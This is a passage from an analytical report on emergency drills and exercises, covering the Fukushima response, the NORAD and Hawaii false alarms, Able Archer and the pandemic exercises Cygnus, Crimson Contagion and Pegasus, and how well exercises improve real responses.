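The industry minister asked Prime Minister Naoto Kan to declare a nuclear emergency at about 5:42 p.m. Kan asked questions about the reactors and the law that the officials could not fully answer. He then left for a meeting with other party leaders, and the declaration came at 7:03 p.m., more than two hours after the plant's report. NAIIC found that Kan did not fully realise that the declaration was the necessary first step. The Investigation Committee thought he should have issued it first and asked for details later.

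A NISA official had brought to that meeting a second document that would have delegated some of the prime minister's powers to the head of the off-site centre. The official missed the chance to present it, and nobody completed the delegation afterwards, although the local headquarters asked about it repeatedly. The local staff limited the damage by acting as if they had received the powers. The missed delegation is the most troubling failure for anyone who relies on drills, because officials had rehearsed this step in the annual drill and still left it out. The committee could not fully explain why, but suspected that the officials were overwhelmed and did not understand how important the document was. Participants in a scripted drill carry out a step like this because it is next in the script, so they can do it every year without learning what goes wrong if they don't.

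Most of the important decisions were soon being made on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office, away from the basement crisis centre that was supposed to gather information. The IAEA notes that officials had practised a different process. Nobody on the fifth floor knew until 15 March that TEPCO's head office had a video link to the plant. TEPCO's president and chairman were both away when the earthquake struck, and they had different understandings of the company's emergency structure.

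The argument over seawater shows how confused the lines of authority had become. On the evening of 12 March, Kan asked whether pumping seawater into Unit 1 could restart a nuclear chain reaction, and none of the experts in the room ruled it out. The plant had started pumping at 7:04 p.m., but nobody had told the people on the fifth floor. A TEPCO executive there telephoned the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, and asked him to stop. TEPCO decided to suspend the pumping, and the reactor kept receiving water only because Yoshida secretly disobeyed. Kan approved the pumping at about 7:55 p.m.

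Nobody had settled in advance how far the government could intervene in decisions at the plant. Asking participants in a tabletop exercise who had the authority to order seawater into a reactor, and who could stop it, could have exposed that gap. The exercise would have been less useful for predicting how a particular prime minister would behave when he no longer trusted the people briefing him.

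### Moving people

One rehearsed action did work, the decision to evacuate. Fukushima Prefecture could not find out what the central government was doing, so it drew on its earlier training and ordered people within two kilometres of the plant to leave. The central government ordered a three-kilometre evacuation half an hour later, at 9:23 p.m. But by then only 20% of residents in the plant's host town knew that there had been an accident.

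As the evacuation zone grew to 20 kilometres, the prefecture had to empty hospitals. Its plan divided the job among several teams and put none of them in overall charge, so until 13 March no team thought it was responsible for locating every patient. Officials who knew that most of the patients at one hospital were bedridden did not tell their colleagues, who sent unsuitable vehicles. NAIIC counted 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes who died that month from complications related to the evacuation. A drill with 600 residents could not have tested whether the prefecture could move so many very ill people, but discussing one hospital's patient list might have shown that nobody was responsible for them.

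### Did the tsunami decide the outcome?

TEPCO named the tsunami as the main cause of the accident. If that is the whole explanation, better drills would have made little difference, because they could not have kept water out of the generator rooms. NAIIC disputed part of TEPCO's account, since it thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 first, but it agreed that after the loss of all power "it was impossible to change the course of events", given the deficiencies in training and preparation.

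The best evidence on what preparation could have changed comes from Fukushima Daini, a nearby TEPCO plant hit by the same tsunami. Staff there confirmed that a replacement water supply worked before switching to it. At Daiichi's Unit 3, operators shut down a working injection system with no replacement ready, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. At Unit 2, one cooling system kept running, but nobody could control it and it might have stopped at any moment. Staff did not measure the pressure and temperature in the chamber the system depended on until about 4:30 a.m. on 14 March, some 61 hours after the tsunami, although they could have done so earlier by connecting batteries.

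The comparison is not entirely fair, because Daini still had outside power and its staff were under less strain. The Investigation Committee took this into account and still judged the response at Daiichi inappropriate, but it could not say whether faster action would have prevented the explosions at Units 1 and 3. The objection is strong for Unit 1, which lost its cooling almost at once, and weaker for Units 2 and 3, where the staff had more time. It hardly applies to the unsigned delegation or the hospital patients.

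There is also evidence from Daiichi itself that preparation helped. After the 2007 earthquake, TEPCO built an earthquake-resistant emergency building with its own power supply. The building opened eight months before the accident and allowed the response to continue. TEPCO also improved its procedures for leaving the site, and most of the roughly 6,000 people there escaped the tsunami, though two workers drowned. TEPCO made these improvements in response to a real emergency, and its drills had led to nothing comparable.

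A harder objection is that TEPCO and NISA already knew what a realistic drill would have shown. They had been aware of the blackout risk for five years and had done nothing about it, so they could have ignored poor drill results too. A drill in front of local officials and residents would have been more awkward to ignore, but that may be why nobody held one.

### Harder drills

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Nitta's *Toward Enhancing Preparedness and Response Arrangement and Capabilities for a Nuclear Emergency* describes the overhaul that followed and notes that the investigations had found too few drills for severe accidents. The new rules define emergency action levels, which work much like the American thresholds. According to the Cabinet Office, the government also changed its basic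 disaster plan in July 2015 so that the headquarters for natural disasters and for nuclear accidents would gather information and make decisions together.

The national drill now includes a natural disaster. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* records that in November 2019 the drill for the Shimane plant ran for three days for the first time, and that the two headquarters practised a joint meeting. The government also introduced two shifts for headquarters staff. That year it helped to run a "non-scenario-based" exercise about an accident at the Tomari plant during a snow disaster. The name suggests that players had no script, which would address the weakness that the forgotten delegation exposed. However, withholding the script does not make a scenario hard. The off-site centre still has a role in the arrangements for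 combined disasters in the Cabinet Office's *2025 Disaster Management White Paper* (2025), and players will learn little about losing it if the organisers never make it unavailable.

Drill results now inform regular revisions of the regional emergency plans. In the clearest example of a correction, the Nuclear Regulation Authority decided in February 2020 to revise the emergency action levels, which serve as triggers, after reviewing the power companies' drills from the 2018 financial year. There is much less evidence that the reformed drills would produce a better response. The Cabinet Office reported that the Shimane drill had confirmed the effectiveness of the protective measures, but the government was assessing its own exercise.

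The ten-year review was less reassuring about national leaders. In its foreword, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident criticised the response to COVID-19 because the prime minister's office lacked an effective command structure and the bureaucracy could not switch quickly to emergency mode. A pandemic is a poor test of nuclear drills, since it unfolds over months and different ministries lead the response. But the prime minister's office has a central role in both kinds of emergency, and nuclear drills had rehearsed that role for years.

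## False alarms caused by exercises: NORAD 1979, Able Archer 1983 and Hawaii 2018

After Fukushima, Japan tried to make its nuclear drills more like a real accident, but a realistic exercise can be mistaken for an emergency. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the American missile-warning centre. In 2018 a drill in Hawaii led to a false missile warning on phones across the state. NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983 went as planned, but it alarmed the Soviet Union, and historians still argue about how much.

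### NORAD: a test scenario on the live screens

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, collected satellite and radar data at a bunker in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. On 9 November 1979 its display showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The data came from a simulation of a Soviet attack that staff were using to test NORAD's new computers. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

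Operators had seen false warnings before, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the 1979 warning had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. A useful test scenario has to look like that, so the officers could tell little from the display and had to check it against the sensors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes how the satellites and one type of radar sent data straight to four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. The satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor and the radars detected the missile itself, so officers could check one kind of sensor against the other.

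Within a minute, officers at the other command posts had noticed that the warning conflicted with the sensor data. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars were tracking no missiles. A conference of senior officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

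Some later accounts are more dramatic. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown wrote in his memo that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear force. In another well-known story, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball's date of 3 June 1980 fits better because a different false alarm began at 2:26 that morning.

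Nobody established how the test data reached the live display, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of investigation that the exact failure could not be reproduced, and that the cause might have been a person, a computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for an isolated computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm it built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Separation was a good remedy even though the cause was unknown, because test data cannot leak into a live system that has no connection to the test computer.

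The test centre was still only planned in March 1980, and that June NORAD had two more false alarms. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error came back, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the line check to an ordinary communications message with no space for a missile count.

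Assessments of the danger differed. Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread, and Hart and Goldwater were sure that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and it blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. This seems right, because the officers' checks in 1979 worked on a day when the sensors were quiet and nobody expected a war.

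### Hawaii: a drill that reached the public

Nearly four decades later, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency was still running tests and live alerts through the same software. The agency had spent months refining a drill for a missile attack. An officer would pretend to call from US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, and the warning officers on duty would respond by sending a test message to FEMA's alert gateway, where it was supposed to stop. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gave the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks.

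Early on 13 January 2018 the midnight shift completed the drill without trouble. Its supervisor decided to repeat it without notice as the day shift came on, because a shift change would be a difficult time to respond to an attack. The midnight supervisor mentioned the plan to the day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the officers going off duty. As a result, nobody was supervising the day shift when the call came.

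The midnight supervisor played a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real public alert and included the words "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and of believing that the attack was real. That officer chose the live alert from a menu that also contained the test alerts, then clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which also appeared for tests.

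| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The supervisor plays the recording |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the public has received it |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
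| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert system |
| 8:30 | The agency calls FEMA about which type of message to use |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and starts to create the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones and broadcasters |

Residents waited 38 minutes for a correction on their phones, although the agency knew of the mistake within two minutes. Another 18 minutes passed before staff met to discuss sending a correction. Once staff reached FEMA, the two agencies agreed on the type of message in 45 seconds, but creating and sending it then took 14 minutes. A correction written in advance and a rule on who could send it would have removed most of this delay.

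The cancellation at 8:12 shows why an agency should rehearse cancelling alerts. It was an instruction to equipment to stop repeating the alert, and it did not send an all-clear or remove the warning from phones that already had it. Anyone who had practised a cancellation on a test phone would have seen that the warning stayed on the screen. The agency had run its drill six times in the previous eight days, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018), but the drill ended when the test alert went out, so staff had no practice at cancelling one.

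Other communications were poor too. Calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines. Governor David Ige did not share the correction on Twitter until 8:24, and later said he had not known his password. A state report found that key officials could not reach one another because the mobile networks were saturated. Agency staff had access to priority phone services meant for such congestion, but none reported using them, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). But the FCC did not find that congestion had kept the agency from reaching local authorities or FEMA, so the missing procedure better explains the delay.

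### One officer or a weak procedure?

The state fired the officer, who had confused drills with real alerts before, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*. That history makes individual failure a plausible explanation, especially since colleagues in the room understood that the call was an exercise. But the agency had let this officer alert the whole state without anyone else's agreement. The FCC's final report concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay.

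Which safeguard would have worked depends on whether the officer believed the threat was real. The officer refused to be interviewed, so the FCC could not rule out that they had known it was a drill and picked the live alert by accident. A separate login for live alerts, or a prompt that named the missile warning, could well have prevented that mistake, but neither would have done much to stop someone who thought a missile was coming.

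Requiring a second person's approval would have covered both possibilities. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the FCC, McGinnis (2018) said that this would have prevented the alert, because only one employee had misunderstood the call. The requirement is weaker when both people depend on the same misleading information. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", all three officers might have believed it. NORAD's officers had a better check than a second opinion, because they could look at sensors that the test had not affected. The equivalent in Hawaii would have been to call Pacific Command back on a known number, since its staff already knew that there was no missile.

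Both checks take time. The officer sent the alert two minutes after the call began, and in a real attack, time spent finding a colleague would leave residents less time to take shelter. It makes sense to rehearse the approval, including what to do when the second officer is out of the room.

To fix the problem with the recording, the FCC advised agencies to drop "this is not a drill" from practice messages and to limit which employees may write or change them. The phrase is a useful warning only if nobody uses it in drills. It also has a history in Hawaii, where residents received the same words before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, as KALW (2018) reported from the FCC's document.

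Hawaii soon required two officers to approve every alert and test, wrote a correction template and made sure that supervisors would know about drills in advance. It asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. It also suspended its missile drills. This removed the immediate danger, but staff could no longer use the drill that had gone wrong to practise the new procedure, and they still needed to rehearse sending a correction.

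### Able Archer: an exercise seen from outside

A false alarm can also reach people who had no part in the test. Five days after the NORAD incident, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply was insulting and worried that officials had become complacent about false alerts.

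Relations were worse by November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its commanders practised a nuclear attack on Soviet-led forces. Two months earlier, a Soviet warning system had falsely reported American missiles, a report the duty officer doubted. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been under orders since 1981 to detect any preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). The documents also include warnings at the level of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that NATO's exercises that autumn could lead to war. The archive concludes that senior Soviet figures feared, "to varying degrees", that the West would use an exercise as cover for a first strike.

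The Soviet military reaction is the strongest evidence that Able Archer mattered. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that fighter-bombers in East Germany stood on 24-hour alert, loaded with nuclear bombs. American intelligence records describe "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons". A later American review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), found that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

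Sceptics point out that a cautious commander would also arm aircraft while an opponent rehearsed a nuclear attack nearby. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth, because Soviet-bloc intelligence services closely followed the exercise, which NATO held every year, and understood what it was.

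The two sides are partly answering different questions. The records of the alert are good evidence that Soviet forces took precautions, and the Politburo papers are good evidence that some leaders were afraid. Neither shows that anyone in Moscow was about to order a strike, so popular accounts that put the world minutes from war go beyond the evidence. But even if the sceptics are right, exercise planners have reason to worry, because a second mistake, such as another false report from a warning system, becomes more dangerous once an opponent has loaded nuclear bombs onto its aircraft.

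Organisers can guard against false alarms by telling outsiders about an exercise beforehand. This works well for police, broadcasters and neighbouring agencies, who have no reason to doubt the message. It does less to reassure an opponent who fears that the exercise is cover for an attack, because an attacker would send the same notice. The opponent needs evidence it can check for itself, such as the real bombers staying on the ground.

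### How realistic should a test be?

Frequent drills without notice are a good way to find dead phone numbers and slow responders, but every drill that uses a live alarm is also a chance to set it off. Suppose that one drill in a thousand sends a real alert by mistake, and that the drills are independent. An agency that drills once a month has about a 1% chance of a false alert in a year. At the rate Hawaii reached in early January 2018, equal to about 274 drills a year, the chance is

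$$1 - 0.999^{274} \approx 0.24.$$

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the true risk depends heavily on the safeguards. The calculation still shows why the FCC was concerned about how many drills Hawaii ran as well as how it ran them. Other agencies told the FCC that they usually schedule drills in advance and keep no-notice drills for special circumstances.

Besides running fewer drills, an agency can reduce the risk of false alarms in two ways. It can withhold notice from the officer it wants to test while telling the supervisor and anyone else who could stop a mistake. It can also run scenarios as realistic as it likes on equipment that cannot reach the public. The FCC recommended FEMA's test laboratory for this, and NORAD's separate test centre worked on the same principle.

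But a separate system may not have the faults of the live one. During the false alert in Hawaii, which was an accidental test of the state's full warning network, some broadcasters did not relay the alert because they had not set their equipment to forward it automatically. A laboratory drill would have missed this. Later in 2018, according to the Federal Register, the FCC made it easier to test the national system with the codes of real alerts and began to require reports of false alerts. Some live testing is therefore hard to avoid, and companies such as Google, which deliberately cause real failures in their own systems, need ways to limit the damage.

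Repeated tests can also teach people to ignore the alarm. In 1979 NORAD and the other command posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America and more than 1,500 routine ones, but none involved an actual attack. This gave the officers much practice in recognising false warnings, which probably helped them that November. But Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. The public has even less information than an officer with satellite data. McGinnis warned that false alerts can shake people's trust in the next warning, and a resident who has sheltered from a missile that did not exist may wait for confirmation before sheltering again.

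## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19 and what became of their findings

NORAD and Hawaii repaired their systems soon after their false alarms because the alarms were too embarrassing to ignore. An exercise that runs smoothly creates much less pressure to fix the serious weaknesses it reveals. Britain rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016, and the United States did the same in August 2019. When COVID-19 arrived early in 2020, both countries still had many of the weaknesses they had found.

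### Cygnus: three days in week seven

Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 people. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health services, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, in which local agencies plan together for emergencies. According to Public Health England's report on the exercise, *Annex B* (2020), participants mostly worked where they would in a real pandemic, called and emailed one another, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. This was close to what FEMA calls a functional exercise.

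The scenario was a "swan flu" that infected up to half the population. The exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. The report gives the likely excess deaths as 200,000 to 400,000 in one place and about 450,000 in another.

Public Health England judged the command structure sound but found the country's plans and capacity "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of the plans, and some referred to organisations that no longer existed. Officials did not know how the public would react to drastic measures. Services could not expand fast enough, and the government needed to prepare legal changes to help them do so. Public Health England also listed 22 detailed lessons under these four main findings.

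On the first day of the exercise, officials considered population-based triage, under which an overwhelmed health service would ration treatment partly by each patient's chance of recovery. NHS England had only draft proposals for it. Public Health England later listed what still needed work, including what would trigger this triage and who would make the decision.

Communication was also poor. The eight forums sent in reports that ranged from "under control" to near catastrophe, and the department collecting them could not form a coherent picture of the situation. England has 38 of these forums, so a real pandemic would produce several times as many reports. Local planners were using at least three sets of figures, all derived from the same data. During the exercise, NHS England announced that it was cancelling all planned surgery, while Public Health England kept repeating its standard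 advice and one official message assured the public that the country was well prepared for swan flu.

Some organisations took part with plans missing or too new for staff to have trained on them. A poor performance might therefore reflect a bad plan or just an unfamiliar one, and Public Health England asked readers to bear this in mind.

### Crimson Contagion: a lead agency without powers

The American exercise was much larger. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held two tabletops and a seminar in the first half of 2019, then a four-day functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), participants included 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 15 Native American nations, 74 local or regional health organisations and 87 hospitals. The White House National Security Council and more than 100 private organisations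 also took part.

In the scenario, tourists carried a new bird flu home from China, and doctors found the first American case in Chicago. The exercise started 47 days after that case, when forecasts were for 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

HHS wanted to test a disaster that FEMA would not lead. Federal plans gave HHS the lead in a pandemic, but some officials thought this meant running the whole response, while others thought HHS would run the medical side and FEMA would handle everything else. HHS also had no power to assign tasks to other departments, as FEMA can in an ordinary disaster, and no money to pay them for their help.

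The confusion reached the White House on the second day. Officials had agreed at two earlier events that HHS would produce a single briefing for the National Security Council, and HHS sent one on the first day. FEMA then sent its own, with somewhat different information, using its usual template and mailing list. As with the forgotten delegation at Fukushima, officials did not follow a step they had agreed in advance. FEMA's staff appear to have followed the routine they used in every other disaster.

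Participants estimated that vaccine production alone would cost $6.2 billion. HHS thought it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared, but money from Congress often took two months or more to arrive. States could not tell whether they were allowed to spend existing grants on the response. When Illinois and Chicago asked, federal officials agreed orally but never in writing, so local agencies could not have used the money. Colorado asked a similar question and got no guidance.

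HHS found that the country could not make enough vaccine, masks, needles or syringes, and that foreign governments would keep their stocks for their own citizens. The states did not understand how to ask for federal supplies. Federal officials asked some states how many ventilators were in use, but those states did not track this.

### Warnings that came true

| Exercise | Finding | What happened in 2020 |
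|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Care homes might be unable to take the patients hospitals planned to discharge | English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, before routine testing of them began |
| Cygnus | The education department should study the effects of closing schools | Schools closed to most pupils in March, and many did not return until September |
| Cygnus | The government should prepare emergency legislation | Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March, building on a draft influenza bill |
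| Crimson Contagion | HHS and FEMA are unsure who leads | HHS led at first, and FEMA took over the running of the response on 19 March |
| Crimson Contagion | HHS lacks emergency funds | The White House asked Congress for money on 24 February, and $8.3 billion became law on 6 March |
| Crimson Contagion | Masks and other supplies will run short | States and hospitals bid against one another for masks |

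The match between the exercise findings and what happened in 2020 looks closer in hindsight than it was. The American report has more than 30 headline findings, so some were bound to come true. But HHS put its findings on authority, funding and supplies at the front of the report before anyone knew what would happen that year.

HHS was less successful at predicting how the government would behave. It thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the main disaster-relief law was unlikely, but President Trump issued one on 13 March. It also worried that Congress would be slow to provide funding. Congress took only 11 days, but the White House had waited about five weeks after the first confirmed American case to ask for the money. The exercise could not test how long a government might hesitate to treat a new disease as an emergency, because players joined on day 47, after the health secretary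 had declared one.

### Failures the two exercises could not have found

The late start hid other problems too. By 7 March 2020, the 47th day after the first confirmed American case of COVID-19, the country had confirmed only a few hundred cases, partly because the first federal test kits were faulty and few people could get a test. Cygnus covered treating patients and expanding services but left out the two earlier phases of the British plan, detection and assessment. Britain stopped tracing the contacts of most infected people on 12 March because it could not test enough people. A new influenza virus could have caused the same trouble, so these failures had more to do with how far into the outbreak the exercises began than with the disease the planners chose.

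Other findings depended on which virus caused the pandemic. Governments had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, and participants in Cygnus planned to give them to everyone with symptoms. The virus in Crimson Contagion responded to one of the two main types of these drugs. At first, no drug was known to work against COVID-19. Many people also spread it before they felt ill, so asking the sick to stay at home could not contain it.

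Governments turned to lockdowns, which Cygnus had not examined. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) explains that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission. HHS did include social distancing, remote work and school closures in its scenario, and noted that states confused one another by closing schools at different times.

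Exercise Alice, a smaller British tabletop in 2016, did involve a coronavirus. It used an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome and raised the question of quarantining people who had been in contact with a case. Organisers had rehearsed some of the problems that COVID-19 later posed, but separately and on a small scale.

### Why the findings stayed on paper

None of the 22 Cygnus lessons has a budget or a deadline, though FEMA's guidance would call for a deadline. Some name a department, but the lesson on managing excess deaths is addressed to seven departments, and the final lesson states only that further work is required. In the foreword, Public Health England suggests that the appropriate organisations review the lessons "to assess if any further action is appropriate", which an organisation could do without acting on any of them.

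DHSC's statement says that the government accepted all 22 lessons and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward", which could mean anything from a first meeting to a finished plan. DHSC did not say how many lessons it had completed. An official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) links the lessons to two influenza programmes and to the ordinary work of the organisations concerned. Such a link shows only that somebody was working on the subject, and a later test is needed to show that the weakness has gone.

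The fate of two recommendations suggests that officials were more likely to act on a recommendation if it called for a definite product that a small team could finish. They turned the one on emergency law into a draft bill. Expanding social care required finding beds and staff among many private providers, and participants in Cygnus had been unsure which department was responsible for counting the beds. Public Health England also proposed a review of the 2011 national influenza strategy, which the government replaced in March 2026, more than eight years after the Cygnus report.

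In the American case, HHS could not solve its biggest problems itself, because only Congress could give it a $10 billion fund and only Congress or the White House could give it authority over other departments. It also had very little time, since it finished its report in January 2020, the month of the first American case. HuffPost, relaying *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. That criticism is a bit unfair when applied to the final exercise, which ended only five months before the virus arrived. It is fairer when applied to the longer record, because HHS had designed the series around weaknesses it already knew from the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks.

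Secrecy made it easier to leave the faults alone. The Cygnus report was not originally meant for publication, and the government released it in 2020, four years after the exercise. HHS told recipients to share its report only with people who needed it and to keep it in a locked container when unattended. It became public in September 2020, after a freedom of information request filed in May. Hospitals and care homes that had not taken part could not prepare for shortages they had not heard about, and legislators could not ask why the work was late. There is little reason to keep a mask shortage secret, unlike a weakness that an attacker could use.

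The same staff were also needed for other emergencies. Planning for Cygnus began in 2014, but the Ebola response delayed the exercise. In 2018 and 2019 the British government moved officials from pandemic work to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

### The Inquiry's deadlines and Exercise Pegasus

On 18 July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published its first report, on how prepared the country had been. According to a summary by the law firm Harper Macleod, the Inquiry considered the 2011 pandemic strategy outdated, untested and aimed at the wrong kind of pandemic. The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. According to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the exercise should cover every stage, from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years.

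According to a summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), each government should also publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, with exceptions for national security. These rules would directly address the secrecy and the missing deadlines, but they would not provide any funding.

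The government responded with Exercise Pegasus, which NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* calls the first of its kind in nearly a decade. Its scenario involved a new enterovirus from a fictional island. DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) lists three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025, which covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease. Pegasus therefore included the early stages that Cygnus had skipped. Every government department took part. DHSC planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

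Ministers told the House of Lords in January 2026 that each phase of Pegasus had involved 6,000 professionals, and that the organisers had also used 16 focus groups and four surveys of the public. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026), which reproduces the debate, records a good objection from Baroness Finn, who said that a real pandemic is relentless and exhausting, while the participants in Pegasus played on separate days with long breaks in between. The three days were three weeks apart, which gave participants time to rest and look up answers to hard questions. The minister, Baroness Anderson, replied that part of the purpose was to make sure the right people and processes were in place and that people knew one another. Separate days can serve that purpose, but they provide little evidence about how a team would cope in the second month of a pandemic.

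The public has seen few results from Pegasus so far. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that 17 local forums took part in a tabletop called Solaris before Pegasus and complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. Lord Scriven told the Lords that after Pegasus the forums were clearer about their roles but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained. Early findings went into DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 document and sets out improvements to be made in England by 2030.

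The Department of Health and Social Care plans to publish the full report in winter 2026, more than a year after the last main exercise day. A minister explained, in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), that one report would cover all four phases. A single report is convenient to write, but a fault found on 18 September 2025 can stay unpublished for five times as long as the Inquiry recommended. A short report after each phase would have avoided this. Officials have at least been able to use the early findings in the meantime.

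In other ways the government has promised more than the Inquiry asked for. Baroness Anderson guaranteed one major national exercise a year with published findings, though not always on a pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard for tracking the government's progress. There was no such dashboard for Cygnus. But in November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found the country underprepared. It criticised plans that deal with one emergency at a time, because several may happen at once.

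### Do exercises improve real responses?

*The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* cites a survey in which only 42 of 104 countries had tested their influenza plans in the previous five years, 86% of them with tabletops. The paper argues that a tabletop works only if it is well designed and somebody then carries out the recommendations. This is sensible, and Cygnus supports it, but it makes the value of exercises hard to test, because defenders can always blame a bad response on poor follow-up.

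Researchers who say an exercise "works" could mean that participants feel more confident, know the plan better, do better in the next exercise, or do better in a real emergency. Confidence is the easiest to measure, because organisers can hand out a questionnaire at the end of the day. It is also the least useful measure, since people can become more confident in a plan that will fail, as Japanese officials did in their annual nuclear drills.

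There is better evidence that the exercises increased knowledge. One participant in Exercise Cygnus reported that it had made people outside the health services realise that pandemic flu was everyone's problem. That was probably a real gain, but knowing about a problem such as a shortage of care-home beds does not fix it. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed Crimson Contagion, went further and wrote in December 2019 that the commitment shown in it would "translate into lives saved", which the exercise could not have established.

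Recent research has measured more precisely what teams do during an exercise. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 23 teams with a total of 76 learners, mostly students, in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team had about 90 minutes to respond to a simulated cyber-attack and complete up to 18 set tasks. The researchers graded each task by the kind of thinking it required, on a standard scale that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. They then graded the team's emails about the task on the same scale and measured the gap between the two grades.

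Teams did worse as the mismatch grew, with each step multiplying the odds of completing a task by 0.65 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.90). For a team with a 70% chance of success when the levels matched, one step would lower the chance to about 60%, and two steps to about 50%. Evaluators could use this result in their own organisation's exercises. If a message calls for a judgement, such as whether to inform the regulator, and the team only acknowledges it, they have an early sign of trouble.

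However, the effect explains little of the difference between success and failure. The measured factors accounted for about 4% of the variation, and differences between teams accounted for much more. The researchers also gave the largest mismatch score to the 68 of 340 task records that had no email, although many of those tasks, such as blocking a suspicious internet address, did not need one. The score therefore partly reflects whether a task involved writing at all.

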